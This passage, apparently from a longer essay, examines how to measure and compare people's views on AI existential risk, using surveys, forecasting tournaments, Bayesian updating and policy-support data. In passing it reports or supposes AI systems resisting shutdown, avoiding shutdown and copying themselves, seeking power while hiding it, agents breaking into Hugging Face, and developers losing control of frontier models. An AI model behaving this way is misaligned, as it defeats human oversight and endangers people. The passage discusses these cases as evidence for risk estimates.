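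Other people refuse to trade at all. Psychologists call a value sacred or protected if someone won't give up any of it for money or other ordinary benefits. The Australians who refused a 1% risk may include people who would accept 0.1% and people who would refuse any risk, even one in a billion. No finite utility fits those who would refuse any risk, because a small enough chance of any finite loss is worth taking for a fixed gain. An interviewer can tell the two groups apart by lowering the risk until the person accepts it or makes clear that they would refuse any risk.

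One reply to such refusals is that people cannot avoid all risk. Without superintelligence, they remain exposed to disease, war and other dangers that it might have reduced, so the interviewer should ask them to compare two risky options. A defender of the refusal can answer that choosing a risk for oneself differs from imposing it on others. Unlike a heart patient who consents to dangerous surgery, most of the people superintelligence might kill would never have agreed to the risk. Someone who refuses for this reason is following a moral rule, and a survey should record that rule instead of inventing a utility for them.

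Answers that depend on the procedure can still be informative. A reminder about the long-term future gives people a relevant consideration that they may have overlooked, so their second answer could be closer to what they would think after reflection. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The percentages in the table differ between Britain and the United States, but in both countries the plain question gave the lowest figure and the utopia version gave the highest. Comparisons between groups who answered the same question are therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

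The evidence on how people value outcomes is much weaker than the evidence on probabilities. Researchers can check short-range forecasts against events, but no event will show that a utility of 30 for disempowerment was correct. They can test only whether a person's answers are consistent with one another and stay the same over time. Most of the larger studies also asked the public about extinction in general, so we know very little about how AI researchers value the outcomes they assign probabilities to.

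### Disagreements that facts would not settle

When Schubert and colleagues asked people Parfit's question, those who work to prevent human extinction consistently found extinction uniquely bad, while most of the public did not. Two people, one from each group, could give AI the same 5% chance of killing everyone and still disagree sharply about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. A person can also give weight to more than one view. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that counting only existing people might be one component of a more plausible view.

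Similarly, people can agree about what delaying AI would do but disagree about whether to delay it. In the Australian survey, according to Noetel, 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay prevents 4.5% of 8 billion deaths, or 360 million, on average. But about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 620 million in ten years. Suppose two people agree that AI could prevent 70% of those deaths, or 434 million. One counts only deaths, all equally, and rejects the delay, while the other supports it because they also count the generations who would never be born.

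People disagree about the value of life after disempowerment, even when nobody suffers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a future in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose, because machines are better at everything that used to give life meaning. Bob might accept this in exchange for ending disease, while Alice might think it barely better than extinction.

A few people would welcome AI replacing humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take humanity's place. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The two men could agree on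 the probability that AI will replace humanity, yet Carson would count that outcome as doom and Faggella would count it as success.

The public is less unanimous than Faggella's remark suggests. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, 69% said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 25% said neither good nor bad, and 6.5% said good. The figures for a Chinese sample were similar. The question did not mention AI, and some people may have been thinking of benefits to animals or the environment. But researchers who assume that everyone regards extinction as the worst outcome would misread about three in ten respondents.

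### The future as a spread of values

Describing the future as either doom or utopia hides most of these disagreements. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* proposes describing the future as a probability distribution over how valuable it will be. In a simplified version of the usual story, superintelligence kills everyone if it is misaligned and creates utopia if it is aligned, so nearly all the probability is near 0% or 100% of the possible value. The writer expects something more like today's world, a compromise among many parties, partly because AI may improve gradually and people may be able to trade with it.

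Suppose one person gives a 20% chance to a worthless future and an 80% chance to a perfect one. Another thinks the future will have between 60% and 100% of the possible value, with every figure in that range equally likely. Both expect 80% of the possible value on average, but the first has a p(doom) of 20% and the second a p(doom) of zero. The first has good reason to concentrate on preventing one disaster. The second may care more about many smaller improvements. The writer's examples include AI advisers that don't flatter their users and much more attention to the welfare of AI systems.

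But a spread of this kind combines beliefs and values in a single curve. Alice and Bob both give disempowerment a 90% chance, but Bob's curve would peak at a much better future than Alice's. Someone who saw only the curves would think the two expected different things to happen. To avoid this, each would have to list the outcomes with a probability and a utility for each, then draw the curve from the list.

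## How views change with arguments and evidence

If we know someone's probabilities and utilities at two times, we can tell which changed. Probability theory has a rule for how far evidence should move a belief, but no such rule for values.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% gives odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update on the evidence, a person multiplies:

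new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a new AI model resists being shut down in a test, and this is three times as likely if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Nina's p(doom) was 10%, so her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. Sam's was 40%, so his odds go from 2:3 to 6:3, which is 67%. They responded equally strongly to the evidence, but if a pessimist is someone with a p(doom) above 50%, only Sam has become one.

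If someone starts with a p(doom) of 1% and sees five pieces of evidence that each triple the odds, their p(doom) rises to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and then 71%. A pollster who recorded only labels would see no change after the first four pieces and a change to pessimist after the fifth, even though all five were equally strong.

The multiplication is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so two newspaper reports of the same test should count once. Arguments are harder to handle than test results because an argument may contain no new facts and only show what follows from facts the person already knew. A perfect reasoner would already have worked that out and would not change their view. Real people often haven't, so a good argument can reasonably change their minds, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine by how much.

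### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the book for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

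For the main question, people estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Using the midpoint of each bin, Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same bin.

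| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it. How much people had heard was not significantly related to their estimates before the event, so the newcomers did not move further simply because they started lower. One explanation, based on Bayes' rule, is that people who knew the arguments had already allowed for them. A confident speaker may also sway newcomers more easily. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two experts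 moved, which is too few to need an explanation.

People also became more confident in their estimates, especially if they had raised them. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs, but the added confidence would be equally unsurprising if Soares had just impressed the audience.

The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This compares an 83% chance that people who changed their answers would go up with an equal chance that they would go up or down. Kestin and Soares took the 83% from the results (29 out of 35), so no other percentage could have fitted better. The ratio is good evidence that the shift was not due to chance, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The shift was also modest, since evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 would move someone from 50.5% to 56.9%.

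Labels would have missed most of the changes. Although 35 people changed their answers, the share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people. The bins also hide or exaggerate some changes, since a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change and a move from 39% to 41% counts as a 20-point rise.

The results may not apply to other audiences. These people chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and about half of them are missing from the matched sample. The survey was anonymous, but after an hour with Soares, some may still have felt that a higher answer was expected of them. The only invited speaker, Soares, argued one side. A similar evening with a sceptic would be a useful comparison. If newcomers then moved down by 12 points, their answers would depend mostly on whom they had heard last. A survey a month later could show whether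 the change had lasted.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT gave people on both sides much longer to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked first alone, then in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally they reviewed other teams' forecasts. The organisers also paid bonuses for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

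A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for the risk from AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
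| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI, and the tournament did little to bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote when it announced the results that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

A lasting gap doesn't prove that anyone was stubborn. If both groups had seen the same evidence, agreed that its likelihood ratio was 3, and followed Bayes' rule, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 would have risen from 0.38% to 1.1%, and the experts' from 3% to 8.5%. The gap would have grown from 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points. It is odd, though, that so few people in the XPT changed their forecasts in either direction after months of hearing arguments from people they had reason to respect.

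Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Bias could explain this pattern, but so could a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after 2030.

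Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. Another recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous people and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

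A survey after the tournament gives some idea of what would have changed participants' forecasts. It asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction by AI in the tournament itself. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2% in the tournament. Learning that AGI would arrive by 2070 would therefore be evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the experts. These figures are rough, because the survey question was not limited to extinction caused by AI.

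### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions about AI now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
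| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. We can use the ratio between the two columns as a likelihood ratio. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', so it favours the experts by that factor. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this must be much too high, because the questions are far from independent. Faster progress in language models would raise all four scores at once.

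The forecasts also concern how fast AI improves, which is only part of the disagreement about danger. Even if the results convinced the superforecasters that AGI will arrive by 2070, their own conditional estimate of the risk is only about 1%. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended current trends.

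A survey of forecasts for 2025 had a similar result, though its respondents were far more worried. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, analysed answers from 421 people. Three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. Their median forecasts were close on some benchmarks, such as 40% on the mathematics test FrontierMath, where the best score was 40.7%. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. If two groups predict a year's events equally well, those events have a likelihood ratio near 1 and give neither group a reason to move towards the other's view.

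### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

After the XPT, the same institute ran a smaller, more intensive project. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the experts in the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote, held video calls and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

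The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group moved 250 times as far in percentage points, but the changes in odds were similar in size, with the concerned group's odds falling by a quarter and the sceptics' rising by a fifth. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason their forecasts changed.

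Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years do not explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points.

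Cruxes like this make it possible to record in advance what would change a person's mind. Suppose that a concerned forecaster is at 20%, thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find such capabilities, and would then move to 26%. To be consistent, the forecaster must move to 11% if METR finds nothing, because

0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 11% = 20%

People who expect their estimate to rise on average should raise it now. Once the answer is known, an interviewer can ask for a new estimate and check whether the forecaster changed it as they said they would.

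The two groups also differed in what evidence would convince them. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see AI seek power in harmful ways or lethal new technologies appear. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One forum commenter thought this was strong evidence against the concerned side, since a complicated argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably wrong. This is reasonable, but weaker now that we know how badly superforecasters in the XPT underestimated AI progress.

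The groups were much closer on longer timescales. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. "Sceptic" is therefore a misleading name for people who mostly think the danger is further off. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

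The two groups' different dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. An event before 2030 could not easily refute either starting point, which may be why the near-term cruxes were so weak. The institute published a journal version of the study in 2025, Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, whose subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

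### Changes between surveys

The ESPAI surveys include many of the same questions in different years, so they can show how the field's answers have changed. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for machines having a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI came out between the two surveys.

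Although researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% both times, so the fall came mainly from fewer or less extreme high answers. People answering the question about outcomes were told to assume that human-level AI would arrive, so a researcher could consistently expect it sooner and think it would probably be less harmful.

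Neither "more worried" nor "less worried" describes this change well, and a single p(doom) could miss it entirely. Suppose that someone first thinks there is a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 14% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe before the decade is out. A year later, they put the figures at 60% and 9%. Their probability of catastrophe has gone from

0.40 × 14% = 5.6%

to

0.60 × 9% = 5.4%

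so it has barely changed, although they have changed their mind about both parts.

The surveys don't show whether any individual changed their mind, because each drew its own sample. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. Even if the same people had answered each time, the averages would hide any changes that cancelled out. Results from the 2024 round could show whether the fall from 14% to 9% continued.

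All these surveys took place before the events of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September Coxon and others issued their warnings. The break-in resembles the evidence that sceptics in the 2023 project said would change their minds. Asking the project's 22 participants again would be an unusually direct test of whether people update as they predict. Repeating a question about catastrophe with the LEAP panel could also show how these events affected views.

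### People who report a change of mind

Paul Christiano's change of view is unusually easy to follow because he has stated several probabilities over the years. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without saying how much of that risk fell in any particular year. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September 2026, he wrote that he now believed there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

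He gave two main reasons. AI might soon automate AI research, which could lead to superintelligence within months. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He had long considered this possible in theory, and thought recent incidents showed it was more than a theoretical possibility. He added that the numbers were his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise or stable model.

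Two months later, in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) attributes Christiano's change of view partly to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

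Christiano's answer to Patel doesn't show that he went from 4% to 10%, which would be the update warranted by evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Because Bayes' rule works by multiplication, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is roughly 3%, which is about three times 1% and a third of 10%. His September estimate of 4% was therefore already more like 10% than 1%. He did sound more alarmed in November, but his wording fits both the old figure and a new one, so we can't use it to measure the change.

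The moving deadline also makes it harder to tell whether someone has changed their mind. Christiano's September figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years if nothing goes wrong in the first. By September 2027 he could raise his one-year estimate from 4% to 6% without having changed his mind. If the deadline is a fixed date, the estimate should tend to fall as the date approaches and nothing happens. An interviewer has to ask about the same calendar period each time to detect a real change.

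Labels would record even less, because the three-camps typology classes Christiano as a worrier both in 2023 and now. News coverage can also blur what changed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented Christiano's September statement as support for Coxon's warning, but the 4% and 15% he gave were probabilities of losing control, not of extinction.

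The mathematician Timothy Gowers described changing his mind about AI risk without giving a probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he writes that until recently he worried about climate change instead. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks his old arguments are the sort that come to mind first and that people who have studied the subject answered long ago. He changed his mind after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety, reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a day, and learning disturbing details about the Hugging Face break-in.

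Gowers also admits that he had avoided the subject. He feared that if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could not look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Bayes' rule covers how to update on evidence, but not whether to look for it. Someone who expects that a high p(doom) would demand a lot of them may keep a low one for years by not reading about AI risk, even while responding reasonably to everything they do read.

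If Gowers had given a probability before and after his views changed, we would know how far he moved, but not which argument he had abandoned. A precise figure might also have misrepresented him, since he says he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular position. A wide range, such as 1% to 50%, would have reflected his uncertainty more honestly, but we learn more from his account of his reasons than we would from a figure or a range.

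People also update on each other's views. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that recent events had led him to think transformative changes might come within months, and that Christiano's interview added "further fuel". Christiano's expert opinion is evidence, but he based it partly on the same events, so someone who updated fully on both would count some of the evidence twice.

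We can't tell from these accounts how common such changes are. Someone who becomes much more worried has a reason to write about it, and journalists have a reason to report it, but a person who read about the break-in and stayed at 2% probably wrote nothing.

### Whether labels slow people down

If the critics of "doomer" are right that people defend such labels as part of their identity, labels prevent some changes of mind as well as failing to show them. This is plausible, and a few observations fit it. One XPT participant suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

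Neither observation is strong evidence. People may follow their peers because they trust their judgement, which is reasonable, or because they want to keep their friends, and they would behave the same way in both cases. The 2023 project sorted people into "concerned" and "skeptic" groups, and their views hardly changed, but nobody ran the same discussions without the groups. The participants were also chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they might have been hard to persuade whatever they were called.

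The closest large studies are about politics. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes two American studies, with 6,181 participants in total, that tested whether people's ideology predicts how well they update on evidence. The links were very small and not entirely consistent. This is some reason to doubt that a political identity makes people unresponsive to evidence in general, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the few questions that matter most to a group. The studies also didn't test what happens when someone adopts a label.

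Some disagreements about AI risk would persist even if labels had no effect. The working paper *Why They Disagree* examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI and divides the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. New evidence is relevant only to the factual and causal premises. If two people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, a researcher should check which kind of premise divides them before concluding that either is defending an identity.

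An experiment could test whether labels affect how people update. Researchers could ask all participants for their p(doom), then have a random half also choose between "optimist" and "pessimist" and explain their choice to others. Half of each group would then read a surprising piece of reassuring evidence, and the other half a surprising piece of alarming evidence, with the same two pieces used in both groups. Everyone would then give a new estimate. If labels slow updating, the odds given by participants who chose a label should change less, especially when the evidence went against their label. The experiment would be neither difficult nor expensive, and a version with several hundred AI researchers would provide better evidence on this question than all the evidence above.

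## Which description predicts the policies people support

Politicians and campaigners usually ask about someone's view of AI risk to find out which policies that person will support. No published study appears to have compared how well labels and p(doom) predict the policy views of the same people. But several surveys have measured how closely people's support for policies is related to how dangerous they think AI is.

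### Perceived risk and support for regulation

The clearest figures are in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analyses a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. The average of the four ratings measures their perceived risk. They also rated policies, including regulation that slows AI development and a ban on AGI smarter than humans.

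Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and 0.64 with support for bans. If the answers follow bell curves, someone in the more worried half of the public has about a 70% chance of being in the half that is more supportive of a slowdown, compared with 50% if worry and support were unrelated.

The table shows the share of the variation in policy views that the analysis explained as it included more facts about each person.

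| Facts included | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
| The same, plus trust in governments, AI companies and AI | 28% | 20% |
| The same, plus perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

Among people who matched on everything else in the table, each extra 1.6 points of perceived risk went with about 0.8 points more support for a slowdown and 1.0 point more for bans. Political orientation made no detectable difference to support for a slowdown, and conservatives supported bans only slightly more than liberals did. Perceived risk is therefore a much better predictor of which AI policies someone supports than political orientation.

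A label would lose some of this information. If we split people at the median into "worried" and "calm", the correlation with support for a slowdown should fall from 0.60 to about 0.48, and the share of variation it explains from 36% to 23%. The label would still predict support better than all the facts in the table's first row combined.

These figures may be too high. People answered everything in one sitting, and someone who wants AI banned may rate its dangers higher to be consistent. Perceived risk also isn't the same as p(doom), since three of the four statements are about harm in general and respondents didn't give a probability for any of them.

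Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a question closer to a label, asking 14,239 people in seven countries to place AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to society. Respondents then chose between pairs of invented regulations, which varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and their scope (national or international).

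People nearer the "risk" end of the scale were more supportive of regulation and had a stronger preference for safety. People who knew more about AI, as measured by three factual questions, were also more supportive of regulation. Being on the left or the right made no difference to people's choices.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, which implies that when people could choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety about 60% of the time. Even the less popular kinds of regulation got average ratings on the supportive side of the scale. When most people favour some kind of regulation, guessing that a given person does will usually be right, and knowing that person's label or numerical answers can't improve the guess much.

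Party labels also hardly help predict whether someone thinks AI is developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Guessing "too fast" for everybody would be right 64% of the time. Knowing each person's party would hardly improve on that, because "too fast" is the best guess for Democrats and about as good as any other for Republicans.

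One interviewee, a 62-year-old Republican, Kelly Opp, had "all the normal concerns" about AI but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". A pollster who recorded only her concern would probably have guessed wrong about which policy she supported.

### When labels and policies come apart

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 68% of respondents were net optimists, and Grace and colleagues report that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Even if everyone who was not a net optimist wanted this, the remaining 38% of the sample must have been net optimists, which means at least 56% of net optimists wanted it too. This figure is approximate because only about half of the respondents, chosen at random, answered the question about priorities.

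In another part of the survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher could think, without contradiction, that AI will probably go well, that the public is confused about the dangers, and that a 5% chance of something extremely bad still justifies more safety research.

People can want more safety research without wanting a slowdown. In ESPAI, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, half the share who wanted safety research to have more priority. In the UCL survey of AI researchers, according to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour speed, so this belief, which is neither optimistic nor pessimistic, also helps predict which policies people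 support.

Pessimists also differ about how far policy should go. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which pessimism about AI outweighed optimism and most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Yet the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models. If these researchers resemble ESPAI's respondents, this is a large increase from the 35% who wanted slower progress in 2023. But the original survey is hard to trace, so its sample and wording are hard to check. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies that the American public apparently sees as very different.

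People with different fears can also support the same policy. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

They gave different reasons in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentioned the liberties of the free world and prosperity for all. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

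Optimists can easily sign a request like this because having the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. Maya, the invented person who counts success as 1 and catastrophe as −4, would build superintelligence today at a 10% risk. Suppose she expects to learn more before the decisive step, with one chance in four that the risk turns out to be 28% and three in four that it is 4%. Building is then worth −0.4 to her at the higher risk and 0.8 at the lower one. If nobody can stop, her expected value is

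0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.5

and if people can stop when the risk is high, it is

0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6

Maya therefore has a good reason to sign, and so does someone who would stop now.

An even odder coalition, including both safety researchers and accelerationists, signed a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", but the signatories may have had nearly opposite complaints. Someone who believes Anthropic's warnings could object that it is building dangerous AI anyway, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could object to the warnings.

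### When the probability is not enough

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, so most of them would be classified as worried under almost any set of labels. They still disagreed about where the field should direct its money and effort.

Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. The group leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 mostly wanted to spend more on this, and those who expected it later mostly wanted to spend less, so the expected date, which p(doom) doesn't include, helped predict their priorities. When they chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, technical safety research came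 tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy.

Someone can think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still want the next million dollars to go elsewhere, because other problems get less attention. The probability of a disaster doesn't show how much extra spending would reduce that probability. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed total budget, while others may have assumed it would grow. The respondents were also all guests at one event, so their priorities may not be typical of people with the same p(doom).

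The policies people support also depend on what they expect others to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at the 2026 World Economic Forum but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". People in this position may want to slow down only if their competitors do too.

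A 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, came closer to measuring what a person would do. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

Someone who puts the risk at 3% and would accept 1% gives the same answer as someone who puts it at 40% and would accept 30%, and both should want the country to stop pushing. The answer is less useful for predicting who will change their mind, because it doesn't show how far someone's estimate is above the risk they would accept. It may also be out of date. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, noted that the recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models all happened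 after the survey closed.

### A combined record

A short record could keep most of the information these cases require. It would contain the person's probabilities for the main outcomes, with a range for the worst one; the highest risk they would accept; the policies they favour and under what conditions; what would change their mind; and the date.

*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* is a useful model for the entry on policy. Its options include pausing AI now in one country, pausing now if the whole world does, pausing if unemployment passes about 20%, and pausing if AI causes a major disaster. Choosing among these options is easier than answering Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, because respondents don't have to design a policy themselves.

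Here are the records of three invented people, Hana, Victor and Joan, who are all net optimists. Their probabilities cover the period up to 2100 and assume that governments pass no new restrictions on AI.

| | Hana | Victor | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Neither good nor bad | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Extinction (range) | 1% (0.1–3%) | 10% (4–20%) | 10% (4–20%) |
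| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | 5% | 15% | 2% |
| Pause by the US alone | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |
| Pause by the US and China | Opposes | Opposes | Supports |
| What would change their mind | AI agents kill many people against their developers' wishes | A leading model hides its aims from its developers for months | Outside testers can reliably detect hidden aims |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

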